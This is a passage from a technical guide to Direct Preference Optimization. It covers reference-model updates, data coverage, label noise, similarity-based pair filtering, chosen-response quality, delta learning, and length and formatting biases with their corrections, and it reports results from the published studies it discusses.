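With a fixed reference, the best policy in the opening example still preferred the rejected response by 6.7 to 1. If the trainer then copied that policy into the reference and trained to the next optimum, the odds would again improve 148-fold, to 22 to 1 in favour of the chosen response. Two such rounds at a β of 0.1 have the same optimum as one round at 0.05, so updating the reference weakens the constraint that keeps the policy close to the original model. Each full copy also resets the margins to zero and every pair's weight to one half.

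Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tested two versions of this idea, which they call TR-DPO. A soft update blends a fraction α of the policy's parameters into the reference after every step, while a hard update replaces the reference with the current policy every τ steps. They suspect that once DPO starts lowering the probability of chosen responses, the shrinking gradient makes the decline hard to reverse, and that resetting the reference could make it easier to reverse. When they repeated the toy experiment from the over-optimisation paper, both kinds of update made the chosen sequences more likely and those outside the data less likely.

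Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback showed the clearest gains on a real model. Its length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 was 18.2% with a fixed reference, 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard updates. The model that Meta had already tuned for chat gained less. Its score rose from 40.3% to 43.5% with soft updates and 42.8% with hard updates, and hard updates did not improve its score on Arena-Hard. The fixed-reference scores came from an earlier paper whose set-up Gorbatovski and colleagues reproduced, so small differences are weak evidence.

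Results on the Pythia models were mixed. The 6.9-billion-parameter model with hard updates beat ordinary DPO 49.4% to 41.0% on Reddit summaries, with the rest ties, but with soft updates it lost 40.0% to 47.8%. At 12 billion parameters, both versions lost slightly on the same task.

Updating the reference model loosens the tie to the original model, as does using a smaller β. To compare the two, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B at several values of β and compared models that had moved equally far from the SFT model in KL divergence. Updating the reference made little difference near the SFT model. Among models further away, GPT-4 rated those with updated references higher on qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. The comparison used only 150 prompts, but it suggests that updating the reference has a benefit beyond weakening the penalty.

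Updating the reference during training is risky for ordinary datasets, where every pair has a single label. The weight on each pair fades as its margin grows, which is one of the few things that slow that growth, and each update undoes the fading. A fixed reference is safer for a first run. If that run stays too close to the SFT model, updates are worth trying, provided that the team measures drift from the original model. The implicit rewards in the training log will show only the drift since the last update.

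Hugging Face's trainer doesn't update the reference model by default. If a user turns updating on, the default settings blend 60% of the policy into the reference every 512 steps. This combines the soft and hard schemes and differs from both versions that Gorbatovski and colleagues tested. One pass over 64,000 pairs in batches of 128 takes 500 steps, so at the default interval the run would finish before the first update. Gorbatovski and colleagues used an interval of 32 steps for Llama 3. Updating also doesn't work with reference probabilities computed in advance, or with adapter training that keeps no separate copy of the reference model.

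## Selecting preference pairs

Four criteria are worth checking before training: the preference pairs cover what the model is likely to write, their labels are reliable, the two responses in each pair differ enough, and the chosen response is good. These criteria can conflict. For example, pairs sampled from the model cover its typical outputs well, but often contain two nearly identical responses.

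### Coverage, and why DPO needs more of it than RLHF

Coverage describes how well the responses in a dataset represent those that a policy might produce. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare two versions of it, assuming that the reference model wrote the responses in the dataset. Global coverage requires a constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ such that, for every possible policy π,

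$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

Local coverage requires such a bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

Suppose DPO's implicit reward matches the true reward with a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on responses from the reference model. Under global coverage, the trained policy then falls short of the best policy by at most a constant multiple of $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Here $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is the typical error on the data, and $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ limits how much that error can grow when the policy moves to responses that are rare in the data.

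This guarantee is almost useless for a real language model, because "every possible policy" includes one that always writes the same unlikely response. If the reference model gives that response a log-probability of −40, the constant is at least $e^{40}$, or about $2\times10^{17}$.

Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee. Song and colleagues prove this with a counterexample of three responses, one of which has zero probability under the reference model. If the implicit rewards of the other two are slightly too low, the error on the data is tiny, but the policy gives the missing probability to the third response, which makes its KL divergence from the reference model infinite. Unlike the counterexample from Xu and colleagues, this one doesn't need unanimous labels or large reward errors.

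RLHF needs only local coverage because it measures the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. If the reward model's outputs lie between −R and R, the KL divergence of the RLHF policy cannot exceed 2R/β, which is 20 when R = 1 and β = 0.1. The local coverage constant can still be large, since a policy with a modest KL divergence can make a rare response much more likely. The theorem therefore shows that RLHF's bound is never worse than DPO's, but not that the bound is small.

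Song and colleagues also tested a hybrid, HyPO, which adds a KL penalty on unlabelled samples from the current policy to the DPO loss. With Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries, HyPO lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. It therefore provides some of the benefit of wider coverage without new labels, but requires generating text during training.

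No comparison trains the model to raise the probability of a good response that is missing from the data, so any increase depends on how the network generalises. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that DPO leaves the probability of any response outside the dataset unchanged. This is too strong, because, as described earlier, such responses can gain probability in the simplified softmax model, and some did in the synthetic test by Xu and colleagues.

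Song and colleagues show that when responses share features, DPO can generalise to raise the probability of an excellent response that appears in no preference pair, while lowering the probabilities of both responses in the data. A dataset therefore needs to cover the kinds of response the model writes, but not every possible response. A simple check is to sample several answers per prompt from the SFT model and look for common kinds, such as refusals or a recurring error, that are missing from the pairs.

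### What better pairs changed in the SafeRLHF experiment

Xu and colleagues varied the pairs and the starting model in an experiment with Llama-2-7B and SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 expert comparisons. Each comparison records which response is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each one is safe. The researchers labeled the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and the safer response as preferred otherwise.

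The model had first gone through SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, so its own answers differed from those in SafeRLHF. The next table shows the results of different changes to the training. Helpfulness is relative to a model released with the dataset, and a lower harm score is better. Both scores come from evaluation models not used in training.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness | Harm score |
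|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 | 1.50 |
| DPO on all pairs | 55.4% | −4.19 | −0.97 |
| Extra SFT on safe responses before DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 | −3.50 |
| Also without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 | −4.88 |
| Also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 | −6.82 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 | −5.23 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 | −8.83 |
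| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 99.9% | −3.26 | −10.21 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 | −11.07 |

The extra SFT on safe responses from SafeRLHF itself brought the model closer to the pairs and raised the safety rate by 16.4 percentage points without changing the pairs.

When both responses in a pair are unsafe, DPO still trains the model towards one of them. Removing these pairs improved both safety and helpfulness. Removing the pairs of two safe responses as well made the model much safer but far less helpful, because only those pairs had labels that depended on helpfulness. The remaining pairs all favoured a safe response over an unsafe one, however unhelpful the safe one was.

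For iterative DPO, the researchers went back to the model with the extra SFT and used it to generate new responses, which a learned reward model labelled. They trained the model on the resulting pairs with DPO, then used the trained model as the generator and reference for the next round. The fairest test of the model's own samples compares the first round, which scored 86.7%, with DPO on the unfiltered dataset, which scored 71.8%, because both started from the same model. Even in this comparison, the labeller changed along with the responses. Later rounds also changed the reference model, which loosens the tie to the original policy, so their gains don't come from the new pairs alone.

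PPO matched the final safety rates, at 99.5%, and scored 1.69 for helpfulness, so the loss of helpfulness was not necessary for safety. Anyone who filters pairs for one quality should also measure the others.

### Wrong and contradictory labels

Suppose that 80% of people prefer one response, but a random 20% of the recorded labels are wrong. The share of labels favouring that response is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the best margin falls from 1.39 to about 0.75. The policy still learns to favour the preferred response as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) points out that DPO's updates push the policy towards worse responses when the label on a comparison is more likely to be wrong than right.

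Averaging protects less in practice because most pairs have only one label, and DPO gives mislabelled pairs extra weight. Once the model has reached a margin of 2 on correctly labelled pairs, each has a weight of 0.12. A similar pair with its label reversed has a margin of −2 and a weight of 0.88, about seven times as much. If 12% of the labels are wrong, the mislabelled pairs then have about the same total weight as all the correctly labelled ones. A large network may then memorise the mislabelled pairs individually.

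Real disagreement between annotators needs different treatment from error. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) distinguishes the two and notes that standard DPO assumes all annotators share the same preferences. Teams often reduce several votes on a pair to one majority label, which discards the minority votes that give the margin a finite optimum. When annotators have good reasons to disagree, it is better to keep each vote as a separate training example. Contradictions between prompts are harder to see. For example, a stock refusal may be the chosen response to one request and the rejected response to another.

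Wrong labels are hard to count. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, has no ground truth for the labels, so it compares the methods by training models on the cleaned data. Agreement between labellers is only a rough substitute for ground truth. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) labelled pairs by assuming that the larger of two models had written the better response. GPT-4o's labels matched 80.5% of these. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average benchmark score of 62.9, against 63.4 for the size rule, so changing a fifth of the labels made little difference. In many of the disputed pairs, the two responses were probably similar in quality.

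Training on pairs with clearly wrong labels can still improve a model's score. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) describes mathematics experiments that trained Nemotron-8B on different sets of pairs drawn from the same 3,500 problems. Its score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% whether the chosen and rejected solutions were right or wrong, even when the chosen one was wrong and the rejected one right. These small gains must come largely from something other than the correctness of the final answer, so a small improvement after DPO shouldn't be taken as evidence that the labels were good.

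Checking labels is most useful where mistakes are unambiguous and serious, as in factual answers or safety. In these cases, a team can run tests, verify the answer or ask a second judge before training.

### Measuring how similar two responses are with CHES

Pairs of similar responses can make the chosen one less likely, because the update that suppresses one also suppresses the other. Razin and colleagues turned their analysis of this effect into the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

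$$\mathrm{CHES}=\Big(\sum_k h_k\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_{k'}h'_{k'}\Big)-\Big\|\sum_k h_k\Big\|^2$$

As before, $h_k$ and $h'_{k'}$ are the hidden embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses. The formula compares the two sums given earlier for displacement, with every coefficient α set to 1. A higher score means the two responses are more similar, and it predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability.

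Computing the score takes one forward pass over the data with the model to be trained. The score is the dot product of the two responses' summed token embeddings, minus the squared length of the chosen response's sum. For example, if the chosen response has two tokens with embeddings (2, 0) and (1, 1), their sum is (3, 1), whose squared length is 10. The table compares this response with three invented rejected responses.

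| Rejected response | Tokens | Total embedding | Dot product | CHES | Score using averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very different | 2 | (1, 3) | 6 | −4 | −1 |
| Nearly the same | 2 | (3.2, 1) | 10.6 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Same direction, twice as long | 4 | (6, 2) | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The last rejected response gets by far the highest CHES score because it is longer. Razin and colleagues also found that, in real data, the highest scores often went to pairs with a longer rejected response and the lowest to pairs with a longer chosen one. Keeping the pairs with the lowest raw scores would therefore favour long answers. Using the average embedding instead of the total, as in the last column, removes this effect.

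To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback and took subsets of 512 pairs around the lowest score, the highest score and the three quartiles. They trained a separate model on each subset and repeated each run three times. For every model they tried, subsets with higher scores produced larger falls in the chosen responses' log-probability. On the subsets with the lowest scores, the chosen responses became more likely. Two simpler measures, the edit distance between the texts and the similarity of their final embeddings, did not predict these falls.

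This shows that CHES predicts displacement, but not that training on low-scoring pairs produces better answers. The refusal experiment described earlier comes closer to showing that. DPO on the models' own responses had made them refuse fewer unsafe requests, but when Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rate. Training on all the pairs with an added SFT term, which rewards imitation of the chosen responses, also raised refusals, but by less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results to keeping 5%, but the problem returned when more were kept.

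Most pairs with high CHES scores contained two refusals or two harmful answers. Filtering by CHES therefore left much the same kind of pair as when Xu and colleagues removed pairs with matching safety labels. Filtering by a reliable label for the quality that matters is simpler, so CHES is most useful when no such label exists.

### What filtering throws away

The best filter in the refusal experiment kept only about 19 pairs, which was enough to strengthen a behaviour both models already had. But 5% of a general dataset may not be enough to teach a model to write, reason and follow instructions. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family, finds that the best number of preference pairs differs from task to task.

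Heavy filtering also reduces coverage, more for some prompts than for others. If a model gives much the same answer to a prompt every time, all the pairs for that prompt tend to have high scores, so filtering may remove the prompt entirely. The loss of data can do serious harm. In the SafeRLHF experiment, helpfulness collapsed when the pairs of two safe responses were removed. In general instruction following, displacement is often harmless, so the loss of data may outweigh the benefit of filtering.

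For a general dataset, a more cautious approach is to remove only the pairs with the highest scores and compare the result with an unfiltered run. Another option is to keep the prompts and replace the similar pairs. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proposes generating more responses for each prompt and then choosing which pairs to label. Eight responses give 28 possible pairs, so there is a good chance of finding two responses that differ clearly.

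### How good the chosen response needs to be

Two responses can differ clearly in quality and both be bad. To separate the effect of the chosen response's quality from the effect of the gap between the two, Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and ranked them with a reward model. They trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on different pairs of these responses. The table gives length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2, where the model scored 12.7 before DPO.

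| Chosen response | Rejected response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Changing the chosen response moved the score by almost 11 points, compared with about 3 for the rejected response. In another test, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses the same and replaced the rejected ones to widen the gap. This added only 0.8 to 1.4 points, whereas better chosen responses with a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7. The effects on other benchmarks were smaller. For example, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 79.3% in the bottom row to 80.4% in the top row.

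Plain SFT on the best responses scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2, so most of the gain did not require rejected responses. Pan and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this when the chosen responses are fixed and the current policy keeps generating the rejected ones. DPO's gradient is then close to that of SFT with a KL penalty if β is small.

They also derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

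$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

If β is 1 and the reference model writes the rejected responses, the result is exactly $\pi_w$. Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen responses limit how good the policy can become. But at the usual β of 0.1, the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power, and the policy can go far beyond the chosen responses. If 60% of chosen responses have some feature, compared with 50% of rejected responses and 50% of the reference model's, the optimal policy would show the feature about 98% of the time. A short training run may stop well before that point, but it moves the policy in the same direction, whether the feature is sound reasoning or frequent use of headings.

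### Pairing a stronger model with a weaker one

Geng and colleagues rely on this kind of extrapolation. In their "delta learning" recipe, a small model writes the chosen responses and an even smaller one writes the rejected responses, with no judge. They trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B to prefer responses from Qwen 2.5 3B over those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 data, with responses from much larger models and labels from GPT-4o, gave 63.0.

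The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Geng and colleagues also found that the quality of chosen responses mattered, but improvements added little to the average score once those responses were about as good as the model's own. Chosen responses from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than Tülu, gave an average of only 59.3. Scores rose with the quality gap up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale and then levelled off. Pan and colleagues relied mainly on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares whole answers, so a better-written example may help more than it does on a mathematics test.

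Some gaps between chosen and rejected responses made the model worse. When a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen responses and the 32B or 14B version wrote the rejected ones, performance fell below the SFT model's. Both responses became less probable during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid text much better than its own. Rejected responses should be ones that the model would improve by writing less often.

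DPO also extrapolates from accidental differences between chosen and rejected responses. In an artificial test, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B to prefer responses with three bold section headings over responses with two. The model's average number of headings rose from 5.9 to 81.1. SFT on the same chosen responses instead lowered the average from 5.9 to 4.4.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show why a fixed pair of writers is risky. If a harmless feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's responses and $p_r$ of the rejected model's, a classifier that sees only that feature can identify the chosen response with accuracy

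$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If one model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the other in 30%, a classifier that uses only bullet points to identify which model wrote an answer is right 70% of the time, however large the dataset. On school mathematics problems, a classifier given only formatting features ranked chosen responses above rejected ones 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another.

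In their experiments, OLMo 2 1B gained 4.8 points on average from data written by many models and ranked by a judge, but lost 0.1 with data from single pairs of models. The single-pair runs had higher reward accuracy during training but worse results, which suggests that the models had learned to recognise which model wrote a response. Drawing the responses from nine models without a judge improved the average for three of four trained models, but the results remained well below those from the judged data.

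These results conflict with Geng and colleagues' success, and the reason is unclear. The two groups used different prompts, trained mostly different models and never tested the same pair of writers. A team that wants to save money with delta learning should therefore first run a small comparison against judged pairs on its own model.

Filtering individual pairs may not remove a trait that comes from the writers of the responses. Blank and colleagues trained models on responses from 15 pairs of writers. The log ratio of the two writers' rates of giving in to objections explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Removing the 60,000 training pairs most closely linked to this behaviour did not reduce it. Changing the writers worked better here, as the judged half of the Olmo 3 data, with responses from a pool of 23 models, produced less than half the increase in giving in that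 the full data did.

*Olmo 3* combines 125,000 pairs of each kind, plus 10,000 multi-turn conversations. Its developers first tried using better models to improve the judged data, but this brought no gain. Deliberately widening the quality gap in the judged pairs worked much better, and adding the delta-learning pairs improved overall performance further. Given what Blank and colleagues found in the resulting model, that improvement came with a drawback that the usual benchmarks don't measure.

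### On-policy, off-policy and mixed pairs

On-policy pairs consist of the model's own responses, so the rejected ones are mistakes it makes. But the two responses may be alike, as in the refusal experiment, and the chosen one can't be better than the model's best. Off-policy pairs can include excellent chosen responses but may not change how the model tends to respond.

A small share of on-policy data can help. Pan and colleagues replaced part of a good off-policy dataset with pairs whose rejected responses came from the model. Replacing 10% raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4, and replacing 20% gave 39.2. Truthfulness fell by about 2 points. On-policy pairs didn't make up for poor chosen responses, where the same change raised AlpacaEval 2 only from 25.8 to 27.7.

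A team that builds pairs entirely from a model's own samples has to decide which samples to compare. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains an agent for online research, scores several attempts at each task and pairs each of the two best with each of the two worst. It keeps only pairs in which the chosen attempt scores higher than the rejected one, which leaves about 21,000 pairs.

Using the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one becomes less useful as the number of samples grows. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) recommends a rejected response whose reward is about two standard deviations below the average for its prompt. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the worst of 30 samples is typically near that level, so the lowest-scoring response is a reasonable choice with 30 samples or fewer. With hundreds of samples, it is likely to be a response that the model rarely writes. Either way,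 the reward model must be good, because errors in its scores become errors in the preference labels.

A model's outputs change during training, so on-policy pairs become off-policy. Iterative DPO addresses this by generating and labelling new pairs in each round. On Anthropic's dialogue dataset, Xu and colleagues found that it raised the score from a separate reward model from 0.611 to 0.678. Iterative DPO did worse on programming problems, even though test cases provided nearly perfect labels. The 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 38.6% of introductory problems within five attempts after SFT, but only 34.2% after iterative DPO. For many problems, none of the model's five samples was correct, so the model could supply only the rejected response, and the researchers had to take the chosen one from the dataset.

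## Preventing length and formatting from standing in for quality

In many preference datasets, the chosen response is on average longer and more heavily formatted than the rejected one. A label records which response was preferred but not why, so DPO trains the model towards every consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses.

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) tested this with a feature unrelated to quality. They signed every response in UltraFeedback with a first name that audit studies associate with Black or white people, and simulated annotators who mostly leaned towards the Black-coded names. When a pair differed only in the name, the response with the Black-coded name won about 67% of the votes. After DPO, a small Qwen model gave Black-coded names 99% of the probability at the signature, up from 52%.

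The formula for the optimal policy predicts a jump of this kind. A 67% preference has log-odds of 0.7. Dividing that by a β of 0.1 gives 7, which multiplies the odds by about 1,100. A signature is also easy to learn because it looks the same in every pair, whereas accuracy takes a different form in each.

### How a small length difference doubles the length of answers

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) measured how DPO affects answer length. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, where chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, and on Reddit summaries, where the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. The trained models' answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data, and smaller values of β gave longer answers.

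One cause is the imbalance in the data. The other is that DPO sums the log-ratios of all the tokens in a response. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02 in both a 300-token response and a 100-token one. Their log-ratios are then 6 and 2, which gives the longer response a margin of 0.4 at β = 0.1, even though the gain per token is the same. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.513 if the longer response is the chosen one, but rises to 0.913 if the shorter one is.

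When long and short responses win equally often, a uniform gain per token raises the average loss, so summing over tokens doesn't by itself favour long answers. But it does make an imbalance in win rates easy to exploit. If the longer response wins 60% of such pairs, the best margin is 0.41, and a gain of 0.02 per token almost reaches it without the model learning anything about content.

A higher probability per token doesn't necessarily make answers longer, because a model ends an answer by producing a special end token. But the same loss can also make the model less likely to stop. Suppose the reference model has a 10% chance of stopping after each sentence, so its answers average ten sentences. The chosen response has 15 sentences and the rejected one has 5. Halving the chance of stopping to 5% doubles the average answer to 20 sentences. Each decision to continue gains 0.054 in log-probability,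 and the chosen response contains ten more of them, so with β = 0.1 the margin rises by only 0.054. The lower probability of stopping cancels out in the margin because each response stops once, unless truncation has removed the end token from one of them.

In this example, even a model that never stopped would reach a margin of only 0.105. If longer responses win 60% of the time, the loss therefore keeps falling until the model never stops. Real models use context to decide when to stop, so they don't go that far, but the example shows that a small change in the margin is enough to double the length of answers.

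*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) explains the bias differently, arguing that longer responses have lower probabilities and that the loss is more sensitive to a change in a smaller probability. As with the argument in *3D-Properties*, the weakness is that the loss is equally sensitive to the log-probabilities of both responses. A simpler explanation, which *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) points out, is that a longer response contributes more token gradients to the update.

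The reference model removes part of the length effect. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability per token. It was 0.59 after DPO, 0.82 for a loss that summed log-probabilities without a reference model, and 0.34 for one that averaged them. At the first step of DPO, every log-ratio is zero whatever the response's length, but later changes add up over the tokens. *When Data is the Algorithm* describes DPO as inherently length-normalised, which is therefore true only at the first step.

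The bias has persisted in recent experiments with real annotators. Ferrara and colleagues trained on MultiPref, which contains about 31,000 judgments from 227 people. DPO lengthened answers by 96 tokens from an average of 289 in a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and by 68 tokens from an average of 310 in an 8-billion-parameter model. Longer responses and responses with Markdown formatting each won about 73% of the relevant comparisons, yet DPO raised the smaller model's rate of Markdown by only 3.5 percentage points, which is within the noise. This fits the idea that the sum over tokens amplifies length in particular, although the researchers adjusted the Markdown rate for answer length.

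### How a little formatted data biases the labels

A model can also learn to format heavily when a biased reward model labels its preference pairs. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on UltraFeedback after removing every example with bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs in which the formatted version of a response beat an otherwise identical plain one. They tested each reward model on 200 further pairs that differed only in format. An unbiased model would prefer the formatted version half the time.

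| Share of biased pairs added | Preference for bold after adding bold pairs | Preference for lists after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Zhang and colleagues next used four reward models, some deliberately biased, to label responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then trained the model with DPO on the best and worst of five responses to each prompt. The trained models used bold text and lists more often with all four reward models, including the one whose training data contained neither. When the starting model used less formatting, one round of iterative DPO on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and further rounds increased it.

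These experiments show that DPO amplifies a bias in the labels, but they don't separate the effect of the loss from that of the reward model. DPO also doesn't amplify every format. When Zhang and colleagues tested the implicit reward of Zephyr, which was trained on UltraFeedback, it scored the bold version higher only 37.5% of the time and was neutral on lists, though it scored responses with exclamation marks higher 72% of the time. They suggest that UltraFeedback is less biased than other datasets because its judge scored specific qualities, such as truthfulness, before giving an overall preference. A team that collects its own labels can have its judges score specific qualities first too.

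### Auditing and balancing the pairs

Auditing preference pairs for length and formatting bias takes little computing power. For each pair, a script can record the difference in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases, list items and emojis. The useful figures are how often the response with more of a feature is preferred and how large the difference is. The audit should come after any other filtering, because a filter can introduce its own length bias, as filtering by raw CHES scores does.

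If the longer response wins 6,000 of 10,000 pairs, dropping 2,000 of those 6,000 leaves equal numbers of longer and shorter winners. The lengths may still be unbalanced if the longer winners are 300 tokens longer than the losers and the shorter winners are only 20 tokens shorter. It is safer to group pairs by the size of the length difference and balance the number of longer and shorter winners within each group.

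Balancing means discarding much of the data when a feature is common. Zhang and colleagues had to drop 57% of their pairs to remove all bold text and lists. The resulting reward model was worse at judging content, and its accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

They had more success with a reward model that gives two scores, one for quality and one for format. An extra loss term pushes the correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting towards zero, leaving the format score to account for the rest. The preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, while accuracy on difficult chat comparisons was 72.8%. A team that labels its DPO pairs with a reward model could use the quality score alone, but this doesn't help with pairs that people have already labelled.

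Correcting one bias can leave another in place or make it worse. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model that others had retrained on data designed to remove several biases, but not formatting bias. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

### Penalising length

Park and colleagues subtract α times the number of tokens from the reward in the RLHF objective. Following the usual derivation from there gives DPO's loss with one extra term:

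$$-\log\sigma\Big(\text{margin}+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\Big)$$

The extra term gives a pair less weight in the gradient when the chosen response is longer, because the term already accounts for part of the preference, and more weight when the chosen response is shorter. With α = 0.01 and a difference of 100 tokens, the initial weights are 0.27 and 0.73, respectively, instead of 0.5.

The right value of α depends on the data. In the earlier example, the longer response led by 200 tokens and won 60% of the time, so the best total inside the sigmoid is 0.41. An α of 0.002 supplies 0.4 of this, so the policy has almost nothing to gain from length. An α of 0.01 supplies 2, so the policy's own best margin is −1.6. Training then favours the shorter response, even though most raters preferred the longer one.

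The penalty worked well in Park and colleagues' own tests. Penalised models at β = 0.05 wrote answers about as long as those from ordinary DPO at β = 0.5, but their win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. At equal β, the penalty shortened answers without a statistically significant change in win rate. GPT-4 judged the answers and tends to favour long ones, so the results probably understate the benefit. The tests covered only one model size and two small datasets.

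The penalty also changed how training progressed. On dialogue, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. Later training increased length and KL divergence but not the win rate. The penalised run improved steadily for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. An early peak in the win rate may therefore come from the judge's preference for longer answers, and stopping training there would keep the length bias.

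Too strong a penalty makes answers too short. On MultiPref, Ferrara and colleagues found that α = 0.02 cut the smaller model's answers to 138 tokens, less than half their original length. The share of answers with Markdown rose to 70%, compared with 62% after ordinary DPO, so a different surface feature had partly replaced length. The penalty may also harm reasoning. Meng and colleagues tested it in four settings, and in three of them accuracy on school mathematics was lower than with ordinary DPO. The largest drop was from 49.8% with ordinary DPO to 43.9% with the penalty.

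Ferrara and colleagues propose BA-DPO, which learns the size of the correction during training. It adds a bias parameter to the margin whenever only one response has a specified feature, such as having at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. On MultiPref, this removed about half of the added length. However, the method can't determine how much length is legitimate, because Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes alone can't distinguish a feature that improves answers from one that every annotator wrongly favours. By default, BA-DPO keeps the feature about as common as it was in the reference model, and a developer who wants a different rate has to set it.

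### Averaging over the tokens

Length normalisation divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its response:

$$\text{margin}=\beta\left(\frac{\Delta_w}{|y_w|}-\frac{\Delta_l}{|y_l|}\right)$$

Here $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses.

In the example with 300 and 100 tokens, both averages are 0.02 and the margin is zero. Meng and colleagues' SimPO loss also averages over tokens, but it drops the reference model and requires the chosen response to score higher than the rejected one by a set amount.

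Length normalisation changes the meaning of β, because a response of length $|y|$ now has an effective β of $\beta/|y|$. *When Data is the Algorithm* uses β = 5 for most of its models, which for a 200-token response is equivalent to 0.025 in the ordinary loss. Hugging Face's trainer offers the normalised loss as `loss_type="sigmoid_norm"` but keeps the default β of 0.1, which for the same response would be equivalent to 0.0005. The margins would then stay near zero and every pair would keep a weight of about one half, so training would lose the slowdown that normally comes from weights shrinking as margins grow. β therefore needs to be retuned when switching to this loss.

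Results for length-normalised DPO are mostly good. *Tulu 3* (2024) tried several losses, and this was the only one to beat the starting checkpoint overall. *FuseChat-3.0* (2025) reports an average score of 47.3 with normalisation, against 46.2 for ordinary DPO, with the largest gains in mathematics and coding. However, *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) added normalisation to a loss that already weighted tokens unequally, and results on two chat benchmarks got worse. The paper notes that normalisation also effectively lowers β, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of correcting for length.

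Whether length normalisation helps seems to depend on the data. Meng and colleagues added it to DPO in two settings. The length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.1% to 21.0% when the chosen responses tended to be longer than the rejected ones, but fell from 26.8% to 21.7% when the two were similar in length. The settings also used different starting models, but the results are a good reason to audit the preference pairs before changing the loss.

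Even when normalisation works, it gives each token in a 100-token response three times the influence of a token in a 300-token one, so a short rejected response can dominate the update. It also doesn't guarantee short answers. In one of Meng and colleagues' settings, SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 26% longer than DPO's.

### Down-weighting the extra tokens

LD-DPO, from Liu, Bai and colleagues, leaves most of the loss alone and reduces the influence of the part of the longer response that extends past the end of the shorter one. If the shorter response has $l_p$ tokens, each response's log-probability becomes

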